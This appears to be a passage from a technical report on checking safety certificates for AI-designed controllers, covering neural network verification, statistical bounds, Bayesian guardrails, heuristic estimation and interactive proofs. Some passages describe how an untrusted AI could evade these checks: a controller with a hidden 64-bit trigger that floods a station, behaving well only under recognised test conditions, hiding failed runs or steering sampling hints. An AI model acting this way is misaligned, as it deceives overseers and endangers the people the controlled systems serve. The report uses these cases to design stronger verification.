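The most obvious way to check V is to lay a grid over the region and test every point. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10⁴ points for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten. A computer that tests a billion points a second would take ten microseconds to test the first grid and more than 3,000 years to test the second.

Checking every grid point is not enough, because V might still rise between the points. Ruling this out requires a limit L on how much V's rate of change can differ per unit of distance between states. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, every state lies within about 0.007 of a grid point in two dimensions and 0.016 in ten. At every grid point, V must therefore fall at a rate of more than 0.007L in two dimensions and 0.016L in ten, so for a given L the required rate also rises with the number of variables.

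Random systems take still more work to check, because the checker has to average V over the noise at each state. This average rarely has a simple formula when V is a neural network, but a checker can bound it by dividing the possible noise into small cells. With two noise variables and 100 intervals for each, every state needs 10⁴ evaluations, so a grid of 10⁴ states needs 10⁸. The certificates that Žikelić and colleagues learned for their nine-room task, which proved modest success rates, were for a random system.

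### Bounding a whole region at once

Solvers do better than grids because they handle many states at once. The solver that Abate and colleagues used can settle questions about polynomials exactly, as in the hand-worked argument with (y − 2)². But most neural networks aren't polynomials. They are usually built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For these networks, the leading tools use bound propagation, which computes limits on the neurons' values layer by layer.

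Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network computes 1.5 − a − b, where a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). The output is never below 0.5, because a + b is the size of x without its sign. A method that tracks only ranges finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so it can't rule out an output of −0.5. Linear bounds keep the connection with x:

a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2, which add up to a + b ≤ 1.

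The output is therefore at least 0.5, and one short calculation has covered every x in the range.

If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem and bounds each part separately, a method called branch and bound. It can divide the region, or treat the cases where a particular neuron is on and off separately. Splitting the example at x = 0 would have been enough for the cruder method too, because only one of the two neurons is active on each side. But each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of parts, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion parts.

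*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid much of this work. Suppose two inputs x and y each run from 0 to 1, and the tool has proved the claim everywhere except where x + y is at most 0.5. It then only needs to search x and y from 0 to 0.5, which is a quarter of the original area. In some tests, the method reduced the number of parts by 96 percent.

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a given requirement is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from this annual competition for neural network verifiers that turns 3-SAT problems into networks. A problem with n variables and c conditions becomes a network with n inputs and c + 2n hidden neurons, and an input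 breaks the requirement exactly when it solves the 3-SAT problem. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Accepting a certificate means proving that no input breaks the requirement, which is harder to do with a short proof than showing that one does.

The checker doesn't have to handle every network, because the proposer can train one that is easy to verify. Such training helps, but some properties can still take too long to check. Another VNN-COMP benchmark uses six image classifiers that its designer trained with verification in mind. The designer tested α,β-CROWN, the verifier that later won the 2026 competition, on 60,000 questions about these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It timed out on 5 percent of the questions overall, and on 14 percent of those about the worst network.

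### Training time and checking time

Abate and colleagues give total and checking times for four systems. The table shows the checking time for each system and the rest of the total time, which is mostly training.

| Variables | Radius of the region | Training (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 10.73 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 33.11 |

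The first row is the system worked through above, with a network of 50 hidden neurons. Checking took 11 percent of the time for that system, but more than 99 percent for the one in the last row. Four small systems are too few to establish a trend, though the researchers note that the solver is sensitive to the number of variables. It was also sensitive to network size. For the first system, the whole process took 12 seconds with 50 neurons and 372 seconds with 200. All runs using networks with two hidden layers timed out once the radius reached 200.

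*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment, supported by *Safeguarded AI* funding, on 194 verification tasks from ten digital circuit designs. The circuits have finitely many states, but often far too many to list. Each certificate is a neural network with hidden layers of only eight and five neurons. Its output must fall whenever the circuit takes a certain kind of step towards breaking its specification. Since the output can't fall for ever, the circuit can't break the specification. The researchers rounded the trained weights to whole-number form before checking, so the solver checked the exact arithmetic the certificate uses.

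With a limit of five hours per task, the method solved 93 percent of them. A leading commercial tool solved 80 percent, and the two best academic tools solved 60 and 29 percent. Training usually took less than five minutes, and only four tasks needed a second round after a counterexample. But checking took longer than training on 97 percent of the tasks, and at least ten times as long on 46 percent. The paper lists long checking times among the method's main limitations.

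Part of this gap arises because training could use all eight of the processor's threads, while the solver used only one. But eight threads can't account for a tenfold difference, so on nearly half the tasks checking also took more computation than training.

These results contradict Ammann's claim as she states it, but they support a weaker one. Giacobbe and colleagues make much the same claim as Ammann in their abstract, but in their introduction they compare checking a certificate with solving the whole problem directly. They have good evidence for that comparison. Within eight minutes per task, training and checking together completed as many tasks as the better academic tool did in five hours. Using a certificate saves a lot of work, but checking it accounts for most of the work that remains.

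A careful proposer would run the same check before submitting a certificate, so finding one would always take at least as long as checking it. But receiving a finished network may save the checker very little time. In the last row of the table, it saves at most the 0.16 seconds of training and the time spent on any checks of rejected candidates. A less careful proposer could submit networks straight from training and leave all the checking to the recipient.

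### The present scale

The figures that advocates cited, about a hundred neurons for 2017 and about a million for 2022, concerned different kinds of question. The earlier figure dates from the time of the first proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each. Those proofs covered limited ranges of the aircraft's positions and speeds. The later figure concerned whether very small changes to a given picture could change an image classifier's answer.

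The original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu questions with a limit of under two minutes per question. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 percent. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

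The competition's safety certificates are far smaller. One benchmark contains 12 of them, for control systems with two to six variables, and each network has between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. Its designers note that a certificate must hold across the whole state space, whereas most other benchmarks cover only a small region around a data point. Three verifiers settled all 12, with an average time limit of about a minute and a half. They proved six certificates valid and found counterexamples to the other six, so the check can catch faulty certificates at this scale.

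Another benchmark concerns a Lyapunov function for a drone moving in a vertical plane. The system has six variables, and the network has only 275 parameters, including those of a small network used in place of the drone's equations of motion. The designers divided the region into rings by the value of V and posed a separate question for each ring. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a collection of published results, lists 142 million parts for 40 such questions with α,β-CROWN, and 5.3 million with the trimming method added. The listed time fell by much less, from 115 seconds to 84. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the tool's developers reported a larger reduction on Lyapunov functions, of more than half the running time.

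With six variables, these tools are much better than checking a grid of a trillion points, but the checks also start to become unreliable. For example, Henzinger and colleagues couldn't finish the full check of the satellite certificate in two hours.

One benchmark in the competition uses networks with many more inputs, up to 402. These networks predict good settings for a power grid, and the task is to check whether their predictions would overload a line or violate other physical limits. The checks cover only small changes around a pattern of demand for which engineers already know a solution. A certificate for the grid's controller would have to cover every pattern of demand that the world model allows, as well as everything that might happen afterwards. At present, that probably requires splitting the grid into parts with few variables each and combining their certificates.

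### Trusting the answer "no counterexample"

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it and seeing the requirement fail. But if the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, people have to trust the verifier, which is a much larger program than the few hundred lines that advocates of guaranteed-safe AI have in mind. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the verifier that came fourth in the competition, 58 for another well-established one and one for the winner. The runner-up had none, although an AI coding agent had written it in two months. These counts may be too low, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer, and a false proof is normally discovered only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

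Rounding causes further disagreements. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that broke a requirement on one kind of hardware but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, so their proofs don't strictly cover the network as it runs on a computer. A trusted checker would have to account for rounding or work with networks whose weights are whole numbers, as Giacobbe and colleagues did.

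The competition's organisers hope to eventually require a proof for every claim that no counterexample exists. For branch and bound, such a proof could list each part with the bounds that settle it, and a small program could check the parts one at a time. But the proof would grow with the number of parts. At one kilobyte per part, a proof covering the 5.3 million parts in the drone benchmark would take up about 5.3 gigabytes, while the 275 numbers it concerns fit in about one kilobyte.

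## Statistical bounds and converging estimates in place of proofs

Proving that a drone's certificate holds may take millions of steps, but a computer can simulate one flight in a moment. Engineers who can't obtain the proof can instead simulate many flights and count the crashes. This produces statistical evidence, some kinds of which are allowed under the definition of guaranteed-safe AI.

### The ladder of verifiers

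Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
| 4 | Invents new tests in response to the system's outputs |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to choose tests |
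| 6 | Samples so that it would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Does the same, but looks first where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Also gives a formula for how much it has not yet covered |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Gives such a bound with a proof that people can read and check |

According to "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. A verifier at level 6 or 7 would eventually find every failure, but nobody can say how long that will take. At level 8, an engineer can stop the verifier after an hour and still know what it has established.

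### How many runs a bound needs

Plain random sampling gives a bound of the kind that level 8 requires. Suppose a controller causes harm with probability p in each simulated run. It gets through one run without harm with probability 1 − p, and through n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99 percent confidence, a controller that is too dangerous must have at most a 1 percent chance of passing, so

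(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which for small p gives n ≥ ln(100)/p, or about 4.6/p.

If no run ends in harm, about 46,000 runs are enough for a limit of one in ten thousand on the chance of harm per run. A limit of one in a million takes 4.6 million runs, and one in a billion takes 4.6 billion.

The number of states doesn't appear in this formula. The 30-pump station has about 10¹⁸ joint states, but a run visits only one of them each hour. If simulating a day takes a millisecond, 46,000 runs take 46 seconds, and even 4.6 billion take only 53 days on one processor. But if each run used a storm model that takes an hour, 46,000 runs would take one computer more than five years, though many computers could share the work.

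Checking actions one at a time makes the risk limit for each action much stricter. If an AI takes a thousand actions a year and the yearly risk must stay below one in ten thousand, each action may carry a risk of only one in ten million. Testing each action then requires 46 million runs, which take almost 13 hours at a millisecond per run. Testing the controller over whole simulated years takes far less work. It requires 46,000 runs, which take almost 13 hours in total if each year takes one second to simulate.

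The 1 percent chance of error also adds up when an AI keeps submitting controllers until one passes, as it would under Dalrymple's plan to use the checker during training. If 100 controllers are all too dangerous, the chance that at least one passes is up to 63 percent. Reducing the chance of a false pass from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only three times as many runs, 13.8/p, because n grows with the logarithm of the confidence required.

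Computer scientists call this use of simulation statistical model checking. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) describe a version for Markov decision processes whose probabilities are not known exactly, and they call the statistics in current tools "quite naive". This approach samples the process to estimate every transition probability, so the work again grows with the model, which gives up the main advantage of sampling.

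### Worst cases and hidden triggers

A simulation needs a probability for everything that happens, but nondeterministic choices have none. If an operator may press the "fast" button in any hour of the day, there are 2²⁴ patterns of pressing, about 17 million, and the guarantee must hold for all of them. Testing each with 46,000 runs of a millisecond would take one processor more than 24 years, and an operator who reacts to the pumps' condition could behave in many more ways. Choosing patterns at random tests only an average operator. By contrast, the table of values V needed only one more inequality for each state in which the operator could press the button.

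An untrusted AI can exploit this gap. Suppose it writes a controller that opens every valve on receiving a particular 64-bit code. If the simulation draws messages at random, each message has about a 5 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of containing the code, so in practice no test will find it. The controller even meets the specification when messages are modeled as random, but anyone who knows the code can cause a flood. If the model instead treats messages as nondeterministic, a proof has to cover every possible message, including the code, so the checker rejects the controller.

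Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a system might recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well only when it sees them. In a simulation, the tester can largely prevent this by drawing the test conditions at random after the AI has submitted its controller. The bound then holds regardless of how the AI designed the controller, as long as the tester draws from the same distribution that the specification uses.

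### Sampling rare failures

Testers can reduce the number of runs by making failures more common and correcting for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. The gently run pump degrades in its first hour and fails in its second with probability 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. A tester can simulate a worse pump, for which both steps have probability 0.5. A quarter of the runs then end this way, and the tester counts each as

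(0.02/0.5) × (0.10/0.5) = 0.008

of a failure. The average is 0.25 × 0.008 = 0.002, as it should be, but a few hundred runs now give an estimate that would otherwise take tens of thousands.

Another method, multilevel splitting, works without altering the probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains how it breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A program scores each sample by how close it comes to failure, discards those furthest from it, copies the rest and varies the copies at random. If a tenth of the samples reach each new level, an event with probability one in a billion takes nine levels. With 1,000 samples per level, that requires about 9,000 samples, plus the work of varying the copies.

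Both methods require rough knowledge of where failure lies. A splitting program can score simulation runs by how high the water rises, but if a controller fails only when it receives a particular 64-bit code, its behavior gives no sign that one wrong code is closer to the right one than another.

### Estimates that are right only in the limit

Many estimators at levels 6 and 7 start from one scenario and change it slightly at each step, following rules that make them visit each scenario in proportion to its probability in the long run. Suppose the station can flood after a storm or after a power cut, and the estimator has to pass through very unlikely scenarios to get from storms to power cuts. If it crosses once in ten million steps on average, a search of 100,000 steps that starts among storms has about a 1 percent chance of reaching a power cut. If it doesn't reach one, it reports a steady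 figure that leaves out every flood that follows a power cut.

The samples can be incomplete without any sign of it. Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that trust in such an estimate can grow with computation, but that nobody can rely on any particular figure, because it may have missed a whole group of failures. Engineers can start separate searches from every kind of failure they know about, but this doesn't help with kinds they haven't thought of. To reach level 8, they would need to prove a limit on how long the sampler takes to cross between groups of failures. Since approximate inference is intractable in the worst case, they can't expect a useful limit for every model.

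### Bounding harm with many possible world models

So far the simulation has used one agreed world model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how to bound the risk of an action when many models, which they call theories, fit the data. Their oracle gives each theory a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. It then uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible to bound the risk.

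Suppose three theories started with equal weight, and the data have since moved the weights as follows:

| Theory | Present weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The weighted average is about 0.003, so the action would pass a gate with a limit of 0.01. But if theory C is true, the action causes harm almost a third of the time.

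The paper's main bound for realistic data ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every moment. While it is in the set, the set's highest prediction is an upper bound on the true risk. In the example, 99 percent confidence requires α to be below 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.0033. Theory C then stays in the set, the bound is 0.3, and the gate refuses. Raising α to 0.02 removes theory C and lowers the bound to 0.001, but lowers the confidence to about 94 percent.

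The proof uses the same argument as the pump's certificate. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its weight never rises on average, so the reciprocal is a supermartingale. The chance that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ.

The theorem requires the set of theories to be countable, meaning that someone could number them all, and to include the true theory with a prior weight above zero. The observations need not be independent. A second theorem does assume independence, and also that no two theories are equivalent. It uses the single theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm, and from some moment on, that theory's prediction is certain to be an upper bound. But the theorem doesn't specify when that moment comes, so the guarantee holds only in the limit.

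Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a small game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories about the rewards. Too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the game, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. Starting with 1,024 equally weighted theories, the main theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α close to 0, where the guarantee is strongest, the guardrail refused almost every action, so the agent missed most of the game's rewards. With α close to 1, it refused few actions, and the agent often blew itself up. In between, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

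The calculation was easy with 1,024 theories, but a hundred yes-or-no unknowns give 2¹⁰⁰ theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights and search for pessimistic theories. They list the resulting errors as an open problem, because the AI that proposes actions might learn to find loopholes in the estimator. They also leave open how to limit excessive caution and how to work with partial theories. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a system of this kind, called Scientist AI. It is meant to explain data and estimate risks without pursuing goals of its own, and could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems.

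### Heuristic estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to estimate the probability of rare failures by analysing a neural network's internal structure. ARC's post *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing a catastrophe by sampling directly would take about 10¹⁸.

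This kind of argument is heuristic because it assumes the conditions are independent without proving it. Anyone who finds a connection between them can add it to the argument and change the estimate. The change can be large, as with the station's spare pump, where a shared cause made the risk hundreds of times higher than the figure from multiplying the probabilities.

Heuristic arguments can give good estimates even when proof is hopeless. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. But treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate of its probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

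#### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton, who worked at ARC, tested four methods on language models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often random text of a certain kind would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true values with about 4.3 billion runs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

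Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for texts that produced the token. ARC's method split the model's internal activity on each sample into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

The scoring made importance sampling look more reliable than it would be in use. The score was undefined for estimates of zero, which importance sampling often produced, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true values. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody would have those values in practice. They repeated the tests with a score that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while ARC's method tended to estimate too high.

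Their own method, which applies a form of splitting to the model's internal activity, gave estimates that were less biased but varied more. Some were far too low because the real activity had more extreme values than the method's assumed distribution allowed. The method usually did best when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, but ARC's method did better when the score penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety gate should. However, a tendency to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound. All these tests concerned single tokens from small models, whereas a harmful plan may be thousands of tokens long.

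#### The state of the work in 2026

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents an ARC program that estimates a network's average output without running any samples through it. The program starts from a formula for the distribution of inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes that distribution's averages, correlations and finer features. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the squared error of its best versions was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation.

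It did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent. At such low probabilities, sampling is worse than guessing zero.

These networks had random, untrained weights. The theorem behind the method bounds the average error over random networks, so it doesn't cover trained networks or networks that an adversary has designed to mislead the estimator. Wu and colleagues list both cases as open problems. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate. It calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag".

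ARC's returning executive director put the chance of achieving the group's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10 percent. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as two bets. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, but less likely than not that finding the explanation takes little more work than producing the regularity. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

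### What another party can check

With plain sampling, the proposer has nothing useful to send except the controller. Every party that wants assurance must repeat the runs, which takes as much computation as the original test. This requires no trust in the proposer, and for a fast simulation and a limit of one in ten thousand it may take only 46 seconds, less than checking many proofs, but it takes longer if the simulation is slow or the limit is very low.

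The checker can't rely on a record of successful runs instead of repeating them, because the proposer may have left out the failures. Suppose the checker chooses the random numbers, the proposer reports 4.6 million runs without harm, and the checker repeats 1 percent of them. If the proposer hid a single failure, the checker has a 1 percent chance of finding it. The recheck gives no more assurance than a fresh test with 46,000 runs.

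The proposer could offer the altered probabilities for importance sampling as a hint, but it could choose ones that steer the test away from failures. The checker can guard against this by drawing half its samples from the original distribution. If it then sees no failures in n runs, it can conclude with 99 percent confidence only that p is below 9.2/n, twice the bound from plain sampling. The hint may help the checker find a failure sooner, but it doesn't make a test without failures stronger evidence of safety unless someone proves where all the failures lie.

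In the Bayesian approach, someone who wants an action refused can name one theory that predicts harm, and anyone can calculate how well it fits the data. To justify approval, the oracle must show that no sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. This claim again covers every alternative, and Bengio and colleagues propose no short certificate for it.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) method produces an explanation of the network's structure that can be handed over for an estimating program to read. ARC expects that this explanation may be as long as the network and as unreadable to people. In the general case, ARC hopes only to match sampling, so it allows the estimator as much time as sampling would take. Structured networks might need much less time.

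An incomplete explanation is also harder to detect than an incomplete proof. A checker rejects a proof that is missing a necessary line, but if a heuristic argument omits a shared cause, the estimator still returns a number, which may be hundreds of times too low. ARC plans to find structure by watching the network's training, partly because most cryptographers believe that a program's code can be scrambled so that it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. An outsider who receives only the finished network would have to trust whoever watched the training.

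## Interactive and cryptographic proofs that shorten the check

Repeating 1 percent of a proposer's simulation runs has only a 1 percent chance of exposing a single hidden failure. Spot checks work much better if one lie forces the proposer to give wrong answers almost everywhere. In an interactive proof, the checker achieves this by asking random questions, choosing each one after receiving the previous answer. In guaranteed-safe AI, the proposer would be the prover, the program that answers these questions.

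*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) gives a simple example. A prover claims that two networks differ in more than the names of their points. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its names and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks really differ, a prover with enough computing time can always tell. If they differ only in names, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one was picked, so any prover is right only half the time. After 20 rounds, a false claim has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

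### One round of sum-check

The sum-check protocol works for a much wider range of claims. Suppose a tank overflows if its valve is stuck and at least one of its two pumps has failed. Let x and y be 1 for a failed pump and z be 1 for a stuck valve, and let each be 0 otherwise. The protocol first turns logic into arithmetic: "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The condition for an overflow is then

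g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z,

which is 1 for the three bad settings and 0 for the other five. The prover claims that the eight values add up to 3. All calculations are modulo a prime number, here 101, so the numbers start again from 0 after 100.

In the first round, the prover leaves x open and adds up g over the four settings of y and z. It sends the result,

s(x) = x + 1.

The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and calculates s(7) = 8. The prover now has to show that g(7, y, z) adds up to 8 over the four settings of y and z. A pump can't be in state 7, but the polynomial still has a value there. Two more rounds fix y and z in the same way, and the checker then calculates a single value of g itself.

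Now suppose the prover claims that there are only two bad settings. It must send a straight line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, such as s(x) = 1. This differs from the true line, x + 1, and two different lines meet at most once, in this case at x = 0. If the checker picks any other number, the prover has to defend another false claim. If it picks 7, for example, the prover has to show that the four remaining values add up to 1, but they add up to 8. The false claim passes all three rounds with probability at most 3/101.

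The prover must not learn the random number in advance. If it had known that the number would be 7, it could have sent 71x + 16. Modulo 101, this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, and its value at 7 is the true value, 8.

Claiming that no setting is bad means claiming that the sum is 0. With 60 variables, there are more than 10¹⁸ settings, but the protocol takes only 60 short rounds. If the prime is 2⁶¹ − 1 and no variable in g is raised to a power, a false claim passes with a probability below one in 10¹⁶. More complicated conditions produce higher powers, whose curves can meet at more points, making a false claim more likely to pass. Practical protocols therefore add rounds that reduce the powers.

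### What IP = PSPACE promises

IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time checker. An honest prover must always be able to convince the checker of a true claim, and no prover, however powerful, may convince it of a false one except with a tiny probability. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the algebraic method behind sum-check, and Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. A problem therefore has such a proof exactly when a program can solve it using a polynomial amount of memory.

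Deciding whether a compactly described system can ever reach a bad state is a problem in PSPACE. A weak checker could therefore in principle confirm that the 30-pump station can never flood, without reading an entry for each of its 10¹⁸ joint states. The theorem also covers a limit on the probability of a flood within 24 hours, even with nondeterminism, because a program can explore the possible histories one at a time and reuse the same memory. Unless NP = coNP, no system of written certificates lets a polynomial-time checker confirm every true claim of this kind. But if PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, as most researchers expect, the theorem doesn't cover the question of whether some controller meets a limit when there is no deadline, which is EXPTIME-complete.

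The honest prover must still do the large computation. In the textbook protocol, it adds up the values for every setting, which would take 40 trillion years for a hundred switches. A proposer can't answer the checker's questions if it can't work out whether its plan is safe. The theorem also helps little if the model is already a list of states, because the checker has to read the list anyway.

### Provers that finish in practice

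*Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner et al., 2023) argues that nobody used these protocols because the provers enumerated every possibility, even for easy problems. Its prover uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are flow charts that branch on one variable at a time and store identical parts only once. A small diagram can describe an enormous set if the set is regular enough. The paper proves that the diagrams a solver builds anyway encode many of the polynomials the prover needs, and that the solver's intermediate steps supply the rest. In tests, answering the checker's queries took about 2.8 times as long as building the diagrams.

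They tested the method on quantified Boolean formulas, in which "there is" and "for every" can alternate. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. For a domino-placing game of size 40, their program found and certified the answer in 25 seconds. The prover and the checker exchanged about 140 megabytes, and the checker needed less than a second. Another solver, which writes conventional certificates, took 81 minutes and produced 7.8 gigabytes, which took another 86 minutes to check. Part of the difference arises because that solver and its checker are written in Python and its certificates are text files.

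Czerner and colleagues extended the method to model checking in 2026. On 53 hardware systems, their checker took at most 3.6 seconds and was on average 33 times faster than the prover. The prover took about twice as long as their solver, which was almost six times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that produces no certificates. The 53 systems were those that their program could solve within 15 minutes, so these figures don't cover harder ones.

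The checker's time depends on how many diagram operations the solver performed, not on how long each one took. In the worst case, the number of operations still grows exponentially with the size of the model. Another algorithm always keeps this number polynomial but makes the solver much slower.

To save memory, the program can ask its questions in reverse order and discard diagrams as it goes. This is sound only if the prover doesn't use earlier questions to answer later ones, since otherwise it can cheat as it could with the line 71x + 16. Czerner and colleagues consider that assumption acceptable for a prover that may be faulty but isn't malicious. Guaranteed-safe AI can't rule out a malicious proposer, so it would need the original order and more memory.

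The probability of accepting a false claim never exceeded 2.54 × 10⁻⁷ in these experiments. Running the protocol twice for each claim reduces this bound to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, so an AI that submitted a million false claims would almost certainly get none accepted.

The 2026 program handles systems without probabilities. But the 2023 protocol counts solutions, so it could also certify a probability if fair coin tosses represent the random events in the model. With ten tosses per pump per hour, a day at the 30-pump station takes 7,200 tosses. Couillard and colleagues note that BDD solvers do badly with many variables unless specially optimised, so the prover might never finish.

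### Short proofs that a checker accepted a certificate

An interactive proof convinces only the party that asks the questions, whereas a succinct proof is a short file that anyone can check later. Some systems can produce a succinct proof for the run of an ordinary program. As *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains, they record the run in a table with one row per processor cycle, and the prover shows that every row follows correctly from the one before, so longer runs take more work to prove. The questions usually come from a hash of the prover's data instead of the checker's random choices, so the prover must fix the table before it learns them.

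In guaranteed-safe AI, the program could be the certificate checker. The proposer would run it on a certificate of many terabytes and send only a succinct proof that the checker accepted. Parties that distrust each other could all check the same proof, even if nobody had stored the certificate.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, a student project at MIT, tried this with an existing checker for Lean proofs. For the theorem that n + m = m + n, they measured:

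| Kind of proof | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean proof | – | 2.6 milliseconds | 61 KB |
| Proof of the checker's run | 120 seconds | 135 milliseconds | 5.6 MB |
| The same, compressed | 957 seconds | 276 milliseconds | 4 KB |

For a theorem this simple, checking the ordinary proof is about a hundred times faster than checking the compressed one. But the compressed proof's size and checking time were almost the same for all three theorems in the test, so compression should save the recipient time once an ordinary check takes longer than about 0.3 seconds.

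The main difficulty is the amount of work the proposer must do. Proving a 2.6-millisecond run in 120 seconds is a slowdown of about 46,000 times. The longest checks for Markov decision processes with about a million states take about 30 seconds, and at that rate, proving that one had succeeded would take about 16 days. Faster hardware would help, and so can a system designed for one checker. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built such a system for Lean. It could prove 57.9 percent of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1 percent of those in its main mathematical library within four and a half minutes each. According to Wang and colleagues, it leaves out several features of Lean.

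Succinct proofs also require trust in cryptography. Sum-check is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but a typical succinct proof is sound only if certain problems are too hard for the prover, such as finding two files with the same hash. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and a highly capable AI may be better at finding a weakness than the people relying on the proof.

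A general system also needs a larger trusted program. Couillard and colleagues wrote their protocol in about 400 lines. In a general system, according to *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), the parts that must all be right include the equations that represent the processor's instructions, the cryptographic proof system and the layer that combines proofs of separate stretches of a run. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) says that writing statements as such equations is complex and error-prone.

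The program whose run is proved can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe how Google used a proof of this kind to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common form of encryption, without revealing the algorithm. The security company Trail of Bits then exploited bugs in Google's program to produce a valid proof that it had an even better algorithm, which it did not have. The cryptography worked correctly, but the program accepted something it should have rejected. Researchers are starting to verify such systems formally. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes a Lean library with formal versions of sum-check and several protocols used in succinct proofs.

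### Keeping the certificate secret

Google's proof was a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to certify a grid controller without publishing its design. Zero-knowledge proofs don't necessarily shorten the check. In ZKUNSAT, the first practical system for proving in zero knowledge that a list of conditions is contradictory, the checker's work grows with the length of the hidden proof.

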